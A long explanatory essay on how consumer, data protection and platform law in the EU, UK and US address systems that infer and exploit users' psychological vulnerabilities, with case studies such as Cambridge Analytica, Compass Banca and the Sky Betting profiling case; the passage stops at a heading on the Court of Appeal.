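# Regulating AI systems that model users' psychological vulnerabilities

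## What it means for a system to model a person's weaknesses

Online services keep records of what their users do, and software can estimate from those records how impulsive, lonely, indebted or distressed a particular user is. A business can then use the estimate to sell the person more, keep them on the service longer, or talk them into something. Consumer protection law, data protection law, online platform regulation and, more recently, artificial intelligence law each address a different part of this practice.

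*Vulnerability* here means a trait, condition or passing state that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. An *inference* is a conclusion about a person that a system derives from data and that the person did not state. For example, a system makes an inference when it works out from a change in grocery spending that someone has lost their job, but not when the person types "I lost my job" into a form. *Exploitation* is the use of a known or inferred vulnerability to change what the person does, for someone else's benefit. It can occur without inference, as when a supermarket stacks sweets beside the checkout queue, and a system can infer a weakness that nobody exploits. In *Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, Brenncke acknowledges that the exploitation of shoppers' habits is older than the internet, but argues that data have made it more common, more personal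 and more effective.

### An invented shopping app

A hypothetical shopping app logs when each customer uses it, how many seconds they take to buy a product after first seeing it, how they respond to a countdown timer beside the price, and how often they regret an order, which it measures by quick cancellations and unopened returns. From this log it computes a score from 0 to 100, which its engineers call "impulsivity". Customers with low scores see an ordinary catalogue. Those above 70 see a discount that expires in ten minutes, a notice that three other people are looking at the same item, and a one-tap payment button. The discount and the deadline are real, so the app tells customers nothing false. A customer's score also changes, and might be 40 on a Sunday afternoon and 85 at one in the morning, after a run of fast purchases.

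The app is fictional but would not be hard to build. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that off-the-shelf services such as Google's Firebase already supply app developers with analytics and optimisation tools. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a service shows two versions of a screen and compares the results. Suppose the app shows the timer on some visits and leaves it off on others. By pooling one customer's visits with those of similar customers, it estimates that she buys on 4 visits in 100 without the timer and on 9 in 100 with it, so the timer raises her estimated chance of buying by five percentage points. Repeating this for discounts, popularity claims and one-tap payment produces what marketing researchers call a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how strongly each technique influences a given person.

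### From the log to the harm

Five steps lead from the customer's first tap to any damage, and a law can attach at any of them.

| Step | In the shopping app | A rule that would attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The app logs hours, seconds, reactions to timers and regretted orders | Limit what the app may record, or require consent |
| Inference | It turns the log into an impulsivity score | Restrict the score, whatever the company does with it |
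| Use | It shows pressing offers when the score is high | Forbid the timing of offers by the score |
| Effect on behaviour | The customer buys something she would otherwise have left | Forbid practices that distort decisions |
| Harm | She falls behind on her rent | Compensate her, or fine the company |

Any step in this sequence can fail. The score may be wrong, the timer may not affect the customer, or she may buy the jacket and be glad she did. A rule that applies at the end of the sequence therefore requires someone to prove every step. A rule that applies near the beginning requires little proof, but it also stops a good deal of harmless or useful activity.

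In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo describe a similar choice using the legal scholar Samuel Bray's distinction between harm rules and power rules. Harm rules punish an injury after it happens, as the law punishes a robber. Power rules change the balance of power beforehand, as when a town requires shops that stay open late to fit bulletproof windows. DiPaola and Calo want more power rules online because the harms are subtle and hard to identify afterward. In a footnote, they warn that whether digital persuasion works is an empirical question, and that technology companies have reason to exaggerate their control over consumers, since advertisers pay for influence. That uncertainty complicates both kinds of rule. If effects are hard to show, a harm rule will seldom apply, and an early prohibition may forbid a technique that never had much effect.

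Harm also varies from person to person. In *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, Rossi, Carli and colleagues distinguish how likely someone is to be manipulated from how badly they suffer if they are. Two customers may each spend 60 euros because of the same countdown timer, but one is annoyed with herself while the other cannot pay the electricity bill. Individual losses are often too small to be worth a complaint, and the people who complain may not be the ones who suffer most. Rossi and colleagues cite 2021 figures from the French data protection authority, in which most complainants were highly educated managers.

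### Profiling and dark patterns

Lawyers have a term for what the app does with its log and another for what it does with its screen.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines *profiling*, in the text quoted by Out-Law News, as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and in particular to analyse or predict such things as health, finances, preferences and behaviour. British law has the same definition. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes profiling more plainly in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* as analysing someone's personality, habits and interests to predict or decide something about them. The definition does not require the prediction to be correct or the predicted trait to be named.

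A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that are much harder to cancel than to start. In a recital quoted by Rossi and colleagues, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". The words "in effect" matter because, as Rossi and colleagues report, designers often cannot tell whether their own work persuades or manipulates.

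Profiling and dark patterns can occur separately. A hotel site that falsely tells every visitor that only one room is left uses a dark pattern without profiling anyone. A plain e-mail sent at one in the morning because a model has predicted a weak moment involves profiling but no deceptive design. The shopping app combines the two, though less clearly. Showing a truthful timer to every customer is ordinary salesmanship, or close to it, but the app's timer is suspect because it appears mainly to the people who handle it worst.

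### A score with a name and a pattern without one

The app's impulsivity score is an explicit model because somebody decided to build it, labeled it, and stored it in a database. Language models have made it easy to produce explicit profiles in ordinary prose. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a simulation study, gave a language model the role of a "User-Behavior Psychologist" and had it write first-person psychological profiles from purchase and review data. The purpose was to create artificial shoppers for an experiment, but a retailer with the same records could give the same instruction for other reasons.

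Now suppose the company deletes its score and trains a model on the same log only to maximise sales. The model tries different screens on different customers and keeps whatever sells. Before long it is showing timers late at night to people who buy fast and send things back. This is an implicit model of impulsive people, because nobody asked for one and no variable in the system has that name. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, are chiefly worried about implicit models. They argue that exploitation becomes automatic once a person's condition is entangled with the quantity the system optimises. A platform that maximises engagement will show ever more specific taco recipes to someone who likes tacos, which is harmless. It will also show ever more hopeless material to a depressed user who lingers on it, which may make the depression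 worse.

Strümke and colleagues draw on a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to establish when this can happen. Write V for a customer's impulse control, X for the log, and Z for whatever the model computes from the log. Then

I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; X),

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No computation on the log can add information about impulse control that the log lacked. A log without any trace of it would therefore be safe in this one respect. The shopping app's log, with its hours and seconds and regrets, is likely to hold a good many traces. The inequality shows only that the model could use them, and whether it does is a matter for testing.

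Implicit models can also be inaccurate. *LLM Biases* (2026) mathematically analyses recommender systems that learn from users' past actions but do not observe their mood, context or life outside the platform. The greater the influence of these hidden factors, the more likely the model is to give too much weight to a single past event. One purchase during a night of insomnia might affect a customer's recommendations for weeks.

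Implicit models, which predict a customer's behaviour without explicitly scoring her psychology, are harder to regulate. An investigator can demand a column headed "impulsivity", but a company that has no such column can truthfully say it has never assessed anyone's psychology, even though its customers see much the same screens as they would under an explicit model. The GDPR's definition of profiling seems wide enough to cover both kinds of model, since a forecast that a customer will buy now if pressed is a prediction about her behaviour. A rule that mentions only psychological scores would miss implicit models.

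### Who counts as vulnerable

Traditionally, people are considered vulnerable because they belong to a certain group, such as children or people with certain disabilities. EU consumer law lists infirmity, age and credulity. Tseng (2025) notes in *Making Vulnerability* that a US federal statute restricts the collection of data from children under thirteen. Group rules are useful because a company can know in advance whom they cover, but they work badly for people outside the listed groups. DiPaola and Calo imagine an adult man, with no disability, who drinks to get through a trauma. He may be repeatedly open to exploitation, yet no special protection applies to him.

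Vulnerability can be a temporary state, brought on by debt, grief or fatigue. Tseng recalls that in 2013 the marketing firm PHD published a study reporting that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and advised advertisers to reach them in these "prime vulnerability moments". A statute that lists vulnerable groups would not capture this kind of vulnerability. Tseng follows the philosopher Florencia Luna in treating vulnerability as a set of layers that a person can acquire and lose. Some last a few days, as after a humiliation at work, and others last for months, as during an illness. According to Strümke and colleagues, researchers have found momentary states harder to recognise from data than lasting traits. But a seller can exploit a customer's grief without identifying it, just by noticing that the customer has started buying faster.

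Helberger and colleagues argue that everyone is vulnerable in online markets, because the services search for the circumstances in which each person gives in. They call this *digital vulnerability*. They describe it as architectural because a digital shop collects data continuously, can change at any moment, and can look different to every visitor, which makes it a tool for finding weaknesses. They also describe it as relational because the company learns more about customers the longer they stay, without customers learning more about the company. One of their examples is the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, in which players hatch virtual eggs in incubators, some of which they buy. The developer, Niantic, could vary the creatures inside the eggs, track the effect on incubator sales, and then announce a limited-time event with the most popular creatures and a bulk discount.

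DiPaola and Calo's concept of *socio-digital vulnerability* extends the idea to machines that act like companions. It covers interference with people's decisions, social lives, and sense of who they are. To illustrate social interference, they borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that acts sad to sell its owner a software upgrade. Interference with identity, which they admit is the most speculative part, would include a firm nudging someone into becoming an "outdoorsy naturopath" to sell them camping gear and vitamins.

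If everyone is vulnerable, the term may no longer distinguish people who need extra protection. Goanta (2026) raises this objection in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, arguing that children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills will always need more protection than others, and that a universal concept can draw attention away from them. Infantino and Crea (2025), in *Digital Vulnerability for All*, examine the same risk for people who already face discrimination on several grounds at once. Helberger and colleagues offer a partial answer. They distinguish dispositional vulnerability, the potential to be made vulnerable, from occurrent vulnerability, in which that potential is realised. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable online, but to different degrees, and this does not always become occurrent vulnerability. Special protection for children is therefore compatible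 with the universal claim, but legislators would still have to decide how much protection to give and which groups to list.

Goanta's other main argument is that predictions of a person's susceptibility are too unreliable to justify legal consequences that differ between individuals. This is a strong objection to tailoring the law to each person, but it offers much less reassurance about sellers. A court ought to be right about the person in front of it, while the shopping app makes money if its timers work slightly better than chance across a million customers.

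### The same inference in protective use

A gambling company can see from its records that a customer deposits money more and more often, plays through the night and raises the stakes after each loss. It can respond with a spending limit and a phone call, or with a bonus for the next deposit. Both responses rest on the same data and the same inference. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes treatment systems that match patients to exercises partly by their level of impulsivity, the same trait that the shopping app scores. The app could also use its score to protect users, by hiding the timers from anyone who scores above 70 and holding their orders until morning.

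A rule against the inference would therefore stop both the helpful and the harmful use, and whether the law should allow protective inference is disputed. Helberger and colleagues observe that health apps invite users to trust them with intimate data in return for support, and that this is very close to using the data to sell. They also hold that a company leaves its customers open to manipulation just by having persuasion profiles, even if it doesn't use them now. Good intentions therefore don't settle the dispute, since an app that computed impulsivity only to protect people would still have the scores if a new owner wanted to use them to increase sales.

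## Consumer law and the first psychological profiles, 2005 to 2018

When online shops began to study their customers' habits, the European Union and the United States both had general prohibitions on unfair trading but no laws about psychological scores. These prohibitions apply to any technique a seller might use, and much of the later law on manipulation borrows their wording.

### The European test

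The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), still in force with amendments, covers what businesses do in direct connection with selling to consumers. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair only if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence means the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader who follows honest market practice or good faith. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A generous discount often changes the decision without impairing that ability, and the preamble expressly exempts such incentives.

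Because a likely distortion is enough, an authority can have a practice stopped before it causes damage, without proving loss, intention or negligence. The directive therefore applies at the fourth of the five steps from log to harm, the effect on behaviour.

Judges normally consider the behaviour of the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Under the preamble, a judge decides how a typical person would react and does not need a survey, because the test is not statistical. If the trader directs a practice at a particular group, the judge considers the average member of that group instead.

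Article 5(3) contains a separate rule for vulnerable consumers. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader need not have foreseen this effect, but it must be one the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee. The list of causes appears to be exhaustive, and it does not include debt, grief, loneliness or fatigue. The matching recital introduces a similar list with "such as", which suggests that these are only examples, but recitals only guide the interpretation of articles and are not binding.

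The directive also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. *Undue influence* means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists the factors that a court must weigh, including timing and, in Article 9(c), the trader's exploitation of a specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". An undertaker who pressures a widow to buy the most expensive coffin the day after her husband's death would be a clear case. Article 9(c) comes closer than any other provision in the 2005 text to describing the exploitation of a temporary state, but it applies only if the circumstance is grave and the trader knows about it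 and uses it to influence the decision.

An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as telling customers that the seller will lose his livelihood if they don't buy, but the list does not include profiling.

### The American test

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", with separate tests for unfairness and deception. For unfairness, the FTC's policy statement requires a substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later wrote these three conditions into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, a plain-language edition, makes clear that a likely injury is also sufficient under the statute.

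The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their choice. The agency does not have to show an injury or weigh any benefits. A quiz app that promises not to collect names but collects them is deceptive even if no user loses money. A gym that describes its membership accurately but accepts cancellations only in person, on weekday mornings, has not deceived anyone, though its practice may be unfair.

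American unfairness law does not use an average-consumer benchmark or a list of vulnerable groups, so a lonely or indebted adult does not have to fit a category before the FTC can act. The drawback of this openness is that the test applies at harm, the last of the five steps, where there is most to prove.

### From common weaknesses to individual ones

Lawyers had noticed before the smartphone that sellers exploit shoppers' predictable errors. Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar introduced the term "market manipulation" for this in 1999, as Calo recounts in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). One example is a price of $9.99, which shoppers perceive as nearer to nine dollars than to ten. Every customer sees the same price, and the shop needs to know only that people in general misread it.

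Calo argued that digital commerce changes this because companies study their customers closely, personalise what each one sees, and can reach them at any time instead of waiting for a visit. This lets companies "uncover and even trigger consumer frailty at an individual level", in the words of *Digital Market Manipulation*. Calo thought that consumer protection law was poorly prepared for this, and that regulators would find the resulting economic and privacy harms hard to ignore.

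A little arithmetic shows what a seller stands to gain. Suppose the shopping app has three techniques (the timer, the popularity notice and the one-tap button) and three equally large groups of customers, each susceptible to a different one. The right technique adds six purchases per hundred visits and the wrong ones add none. If the company knows only averages, it must pick one technique for everybody, and it gains two purchases per hundred visits. If it knows each customer's weak point, it gains six. More generally, let r(i, j) be the effect of technique j on customer i. Then

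mean over i of [max over j of r(i, j)] ≥ max over j of [mean over i of r(i, j)].

The left side is the gain from choosing the best technique for each person, and the right side is the gain from using the single technique that works best overall. The two are equal if the same technique works best on everyone, and the left side is larger otherwise. A real company would capture only part of the difference because its estimates of r(i, j) contain errors.

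The example also shows a problem with the average-consumer test. Two thirds of the customers ignore the timer, so a court that examined only the timer could reasonably conclude that it does not influence a typical person. If the court instead examined the practice of matching techniques to customers, it would find that every group had bought more. The directive defines a commercial practice broadly enough to include a whole course of conduct, so a court could take either approach, and the outcome may depend heavily on how the claimant describes the case.

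### What Facebook Likes could predict

Calo's argument depends on how well companies can read individuals. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) had already tested this with more than 58,000 volunteers, who supplied their Facebook Likes, demographic details and psychological test results. The researchers reduced the table of people and Likes to a smaller set of dimensions, then used regression to predict each person's attributes from them. The model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. For the personality trait of openness, its predictions were nearly as accurate as using a person's score on a standard test to predict their score on a retake.

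Each percentage is the chance that the model, given one person from each group, ranks the two correctly. A figure of 88% does not mean that 88% of the men the model labels gay are gay. When a trait is rare, even a model with a high percentage can flag many people who lack it.

Some Likes had no obvious connection with the traits they predicted. The University of Cambridge reported, for example, that liking curly fries was correlated with high intelligence. This matters for any law that relies on people to protect their own private information, because few people would think to hide a preference that seems to reveal nothing. Kosinski believed that the results would hold for online behaviour well beyond Facebook.

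*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advertisements tailored to personality traits influence what people buy, in three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. The researchers had no personality test scores for these people. They used Facebook's advertising tools to reach users whose Likes were typical of, for example, extraverts or introverts, and showed them advertisements written for one type or the other. Advertisements that matched the audience's extraversion or openness produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

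These increases are relative to a very small base. The largest experiment, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. An advertiser would still welcome a 50% increase, but very few people who saw the matched advertisement acted differently because of it.

The experiments also did not truly randomise who saw which advertisement, as Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in a 2018 letter to the same journal. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system then selected which members saw each advertisement, favouring those it predicted would respond. The extraverts who saw the extravert advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one, and Facebook's selection, rather than the match between advertisement and personality, may explain some of the effect. Matz and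 colleagues replied that the delivery system was highly unlikely to explain their results. Without random assignment, the size of the effect remains uncertain, though it would be surprising if there were none.

Kosinski was less hesitant in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he called this kind of targeting an effective tool of mass persuasion. Yet the experiments matched the tone of an advertisement to a personality, for example by using pictures of a party to sell make-up to extraverts. This is very different from identifying the time of day when someone is unable to refuse.

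### The leaked document on teenagers

In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page internal Facebook document marked confidential. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the document described how the company could monitor posts and pictures in real time to determine when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious", and when they needed "a confidence boost". The analysis drew on data from more than six million young people, as Cabulea reported in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017).

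Facebook admitted that the document existed and that an advertiser had received a version of the research, but it called the premise of the story misleading. Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* quotes the company as saying that the research was meant to show how people express themselves and that Facebook did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. Facebook also conceded that the work had not followed its normal procedures.

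The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Facebook denied using inferences about teenagers' moods to target advertising but did not deny making them. A presentation to an advertiser is some evidence of commercial interest in those moods, but it doesn't establish that anyone bought an advertisement timed to a teenager's low mood. Consumer law was hard to apply because both the European and the American test begin with a practice that affects or injures consumers, and the only undisputed facts concerned what Facebook had inferred about them.

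### Cambridge Analytica and the limits of a deception case

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consulting firm whose use of Facebook data became a scandal in 2018. The data came from the GSRApp, a Facebook survey application developed by Aleksandr Kogan. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used it, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), and through them the firm obtained information on another 50 to 65 million. Kogan used Likes to generate personality scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, though Kosinski never worked for the firm. Cambridge Analytica then matched the scores to American voter records.

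In July 2019 the FTC filed a complaint against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Aleksandr Kogan. Nix and Kogan settled. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and did not respond, so in December the FTC treated the facts in its complaint as established and issued an opinion and order.

Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* lists three counts, all for deception. The most important concerned a false assurance that the app did not collect information that could identify its users. The other two concerned the firm's claims about the Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. As National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains, lawyers took the opinion to mean that a false express promise about privacy is material and therefore unlawful without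 further proof that it mattered to anyone.

None of this made psychological modelling unlawful. If GSRApp users had been told truthfully that the app would record their names and Likes and score their personalities for political advertisers, the central count would have failed. That count was also a poor fit for the users' friends, tens of millions of people who had never opened the app and so had received no promise from it. An unfairness charge might have suited their situation better, since they could not reasonably have avoided a collection they knew nothing about, but the FTC would have had to show substantial injury.

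The FTC's settlements went further than the violation by requiring Nix and Kogan to destroy both the information they had collected through the app and algorithms derived from it. The FTC can evidently order a company to give up an inference, but it did so here because the men had obtained the underlying data by deception. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019) reports that the settlements also bar both men from misrepresenting how they collect and use personal information. A successor that used the same model without deceiving anyone would not have violated either order.

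### Cognitive bias before the EU's highest court

European judges first dealt directly with the psychology of bias in 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. The bank offered personal loans together with optional insurance against risks unrelated to the loan, and customers signed both contracts in one sitting. The Italian competition authority thought that this presentation led people to see the two products as inseparable, and it asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank offered other commitments, which the authority considered insufficient. As Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) report in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the authority then fined the bank 4.7 million euros for an aggressive practice, noting that people who ask for loans usually need money quickly.

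The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the average consumer is a perfectly rational actor or someone with limited attention and memory. In *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the CJEU kept the established definition but emphasised the word "reasonably". A reasonably observant person may still be subject to cognitive bias, so national courts can take bias into account, but they cannot presume that it had an effect. It must be duly established that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would affect a reasonably circumspect person enough to distort their behaviour materially.

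The CJEU applied a stricter test for aggressive practices. Presenting the two offers together does not in itself amount to pressure, even if it is likely to create a bias, though it may still mislead. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, explains that an authority may not impose a waiting period, such as the seven days at issue, on traders generally and in advance. It may require one of a particular trader after finding that trader's practice unfair, if no equally effective and less intrusive measure exists.

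Hinrichs and De Hert see a cautious advance with a high threshold. They expect courts in different countries to disagree about when someone has "duly established" a distortion, and they note that the CJEU did not take up the idea that vulnerability is universal. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that how circumspect people ought to be is partly a political judgement about how much protection they deserve, and that no amount of behavioural data can settle it. That seems right, but data can settle whether a particular countdown changed what people bought. Online shops produce such evidence routinely, while a bank branch would need a special study to get it.

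### The shopping app under both tests

The app's statements to customers are all true, so the easiest case against it is unavailable in both systems. Under the directive, however, a practice can be misleading in its overall presentation even when every statement is correct, and this includes misleading customers about the nature of the sales process. A claimant could argue, though the argument might not succeed, that a customer who sees a ten-minute deadline assumes that everyone has the same ten minutes.

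Under the general clause, the company's own A/B test is the best evidence against it. The customer buys on 4 visits in 100 without the timer and on 9 with it, so about five of every nine purchases made with the timer would not have happened otherwise. This is strong evidence that the timer changed decisions, but it does not prove that the timer impaired the ability to decide, because an ordinary discount could produce the same figures. The quick cancellations and unopened returns would help to prove impairment, since they suggest that customers bought things they did not want on reflection. But the directive's rule on evidence concerns the accuracy of a trader's factual claims, and it gives no express right to see experiments on the effect of a screen.

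The score helps a claimant meet some parts of the vulnerable-consumer rule. A company that ranks its customers by susceptibility can foresee the effect of a practice better than almost any other trader, and a score above 70 identifies the affected group exactly. The type of vulnerability is harder to fit within the rule, because impulsivity at one in the morning is not infirmity or age and counts as credulity only on a generous reading. A claimant might do better with the general clause's provision for practices directed at a particular group, which does not list qualifying characteristics. The company would answer that people who enter and leave a category between Sunday afternoon and Monday night are not a group in any usual sense.

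The countdown looks more like the pressure involved in an aggressive practice than the bank's joint offer did, and timing is an express factor in that assessment. Article 9(c) is less likely to apply, because a run of fast purchases is not obviously a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. The provision would fit well if the app recognised a bereavement or a debt crisis and increased the pressure. But if the company relied on an implicit model, the provision would be harder to apply, because the company could deny knowing of anyone's misfortune. That denial would be less effective against the foreseeability condition in Article 5(3), which depends on what a trader ought to have expected.

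Under American law, the FTC would skip the argument about groups and focus on the injury. A single unwanted jacket is a small loss, so the FTC would have to rely on the total across many customers or on the few who fell behind on rent. The company would argue that the discount is genuine, that some buyers are pleased, and that anyone can close the app or return the goods. The last point is its best defence, because an injury that consumers could reasonably have avoided is not legally unfair, however large. The FTC could reply that a customer cannot guard against a score she has never heard of, especially when the app times its offer to exploit her difficulty in taking precautions. The FTC's dark-pattern cases from 2022 onward apply the same three conditions to actual interfaces.

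## Data protection law and the profiling of gamblers, 2018 to 2026

Consumer law covers what a seller does to a buyer. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers an earlier stage, when an organisation collects information about a person or derives something new from it. The shopping app could therefore break data protection law just by computing its impulsivity score, before it shows any customer a timer.

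### When an inference is personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's examination script, the CJEU held that this includes opinions and assessments, so the examiner's comments were personal data about the candidate. A score that a company stores beside a customer's name looks much like such an assessment. An older ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), suggests a limit, because the CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the official's legal analysis of them was not. The company might argue that its scoring formula resembles that analysis, but it would struggle to argue the same about the score.

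An implicit model is a harder case because its internal parameters describe patterns across many customers rather than any one customer. But each time the model picks a screen for a logged-in customer, the prediction behind that choice relates to her. If she requested her data under the GDPR, the company with the explicit score would give her a number, while the company with the implicit model might give her only a long list of screens and clicks. Some scholars have proposed separate rights over inferences, partly for this reason.

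### Rules for a marketing profile

The GDPR requires every use of personal data to be lawful, fair and transparent. To be lawful, a use needs one of the six grounds listed in Article 6, and sellers mostly rely on either the customer's consent or their own legitimate interests. Those interests can include marketing, but the processing must be necessary and the customer's interests must not outweigh the seller's. Fairness, which the GDPR does not define, is a separate requirement, so a seller that has consent can still process data unfairly.

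Under Article 21, a person can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling, and the company must then stop, without weighing the objection against its own interests. The right is strong, but it depends on the customer knowing about the profile and objecting to it, and the app's most profitable customers are impulsive people who may be unlikely to do so.

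Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Advertising seldom has effects that serious, but the EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that it can, especially when the advertiser uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

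### When a weakness counts as health data

*Special-category data* are data on health, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar matters, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Article 9 prohibits their use unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a retailer would normally need the customer's explicit consent.

Two rulings have extended this protection to data that are sensitive only by inference. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The CJEU held that Article 9 applied because a reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In case C-252/21 (2023), the German competition authority had objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites and apps.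 The CJEU held that such records are special-category data if they allow sensitive information to be revealed, even if the information is incorrect or Meta was not looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 applies to all of the data.

Impulsivity is an ordinary personality trait as well as a symptom of several disorders. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. An impulsivity score of 85 at one in the morning reveals little except that a customer is up late and buying quickly, so it is probably not health data. That could change if the company added pharmacy orders to the log, since the CJEU held in 2024 that orders for non-prescription medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the buyer may want them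 for someone else. It could also change if high scores turned out to identify people in a manic episode, even if the company only intended to use the scores to sell jackets.

The rulings do not settle how probable the deduction must be. Almost any record of behaviour has some statistical connection with health, so a rule without a threshold would bring most online commerce under Article 9. Betting records are more likely to meet a threshold than shopping records, because gambling disorder is a recognised diagnosis and an operator can see some of its criteria, such as raising stakes and chasing losses, directly in customers' accounts.

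In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have confined Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic, which would have removed much of the protection for inferred data. The published proposal dropped this change. It would treat information as personal data only for organisations that can identify the person, so a shop that scores its own account holders would still be handling personal data. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. A company with an implicit model might try to use that exception, but it would still have to prevent the system from using the data to produce outputs. The proposal will have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

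### What Sky Betting knew about one customer

The most detailed court examination of a company's profile of a vulnerable person is in an English case about Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online bookmaker. The courts call the claimant RTM to protect his identity. He activated his account in April 2017, and from 28 July SBG sent him marketing e-mails, on average two a day according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). He reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years. SBG suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*.

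RTM discovered the extent of the profiling by requesting his data and then suing. Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a news report on the judgment, describes how SBG kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer and received more from outside companies. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* adds that the data included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether he was "high value". SBG's marketing staff built propensity models from the data, which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model estimated how likely a customer who bet on sport outside matches was to bet during them as well, and another estimated whether a bingo player would take up side games. Others flagged "abnormally high activity" on a particular product so that SBG could improve its offers to those customers.

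Compulsive gamblers are abnormally active, so a model that rewards activity with better offers will tend to reach them, even though none of these models was designed to find them. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be those most at risk. The company had a system for stopping marketing to high-risk customers, but its financial triggers were far too high for a man of RTM's means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. The Guardian reported that when he stopped using the platform, the company was keen to "win back" his custom.

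### The High Court on consent

SBG relied mainly on RTM's consent. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and the company has to prove it. RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. In April 2018, SBG asked all its customers to consent again. According to its records, RTM scrolled through the new terms, ticked the boxes and left his marketing preferences unchanged. He said he had read none of it and remembered hardly any of it.

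In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice decided in RTM's favour. She identified three strands in the law of consent. The first was the person's actual state of mind, meaning what he understood and wanted. The law required little of this, because people are free to skip the small print. The second was autonomy, for which she set a fairly high standard, because the decision to skip the small print must be the person's own. The third was evidence. Boxes that a customer could reach only by scrolling through the text were good evidence of an autonomous choice, but RTM could rebut it with evidence about himself.

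The claimant testified that he would click on anything that stood between him and the next bet. The judge held that his consent arose from the same craving that the marketing fed, and so was not freely given. She called the case finely balanced and, as the UK Human Rights Blog notes, confined her decision to its own facts and period. Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) said that it fundamentally disagreed with the judgment and had changed its controls considerably since the events.

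### The Court of Appeal's reversal

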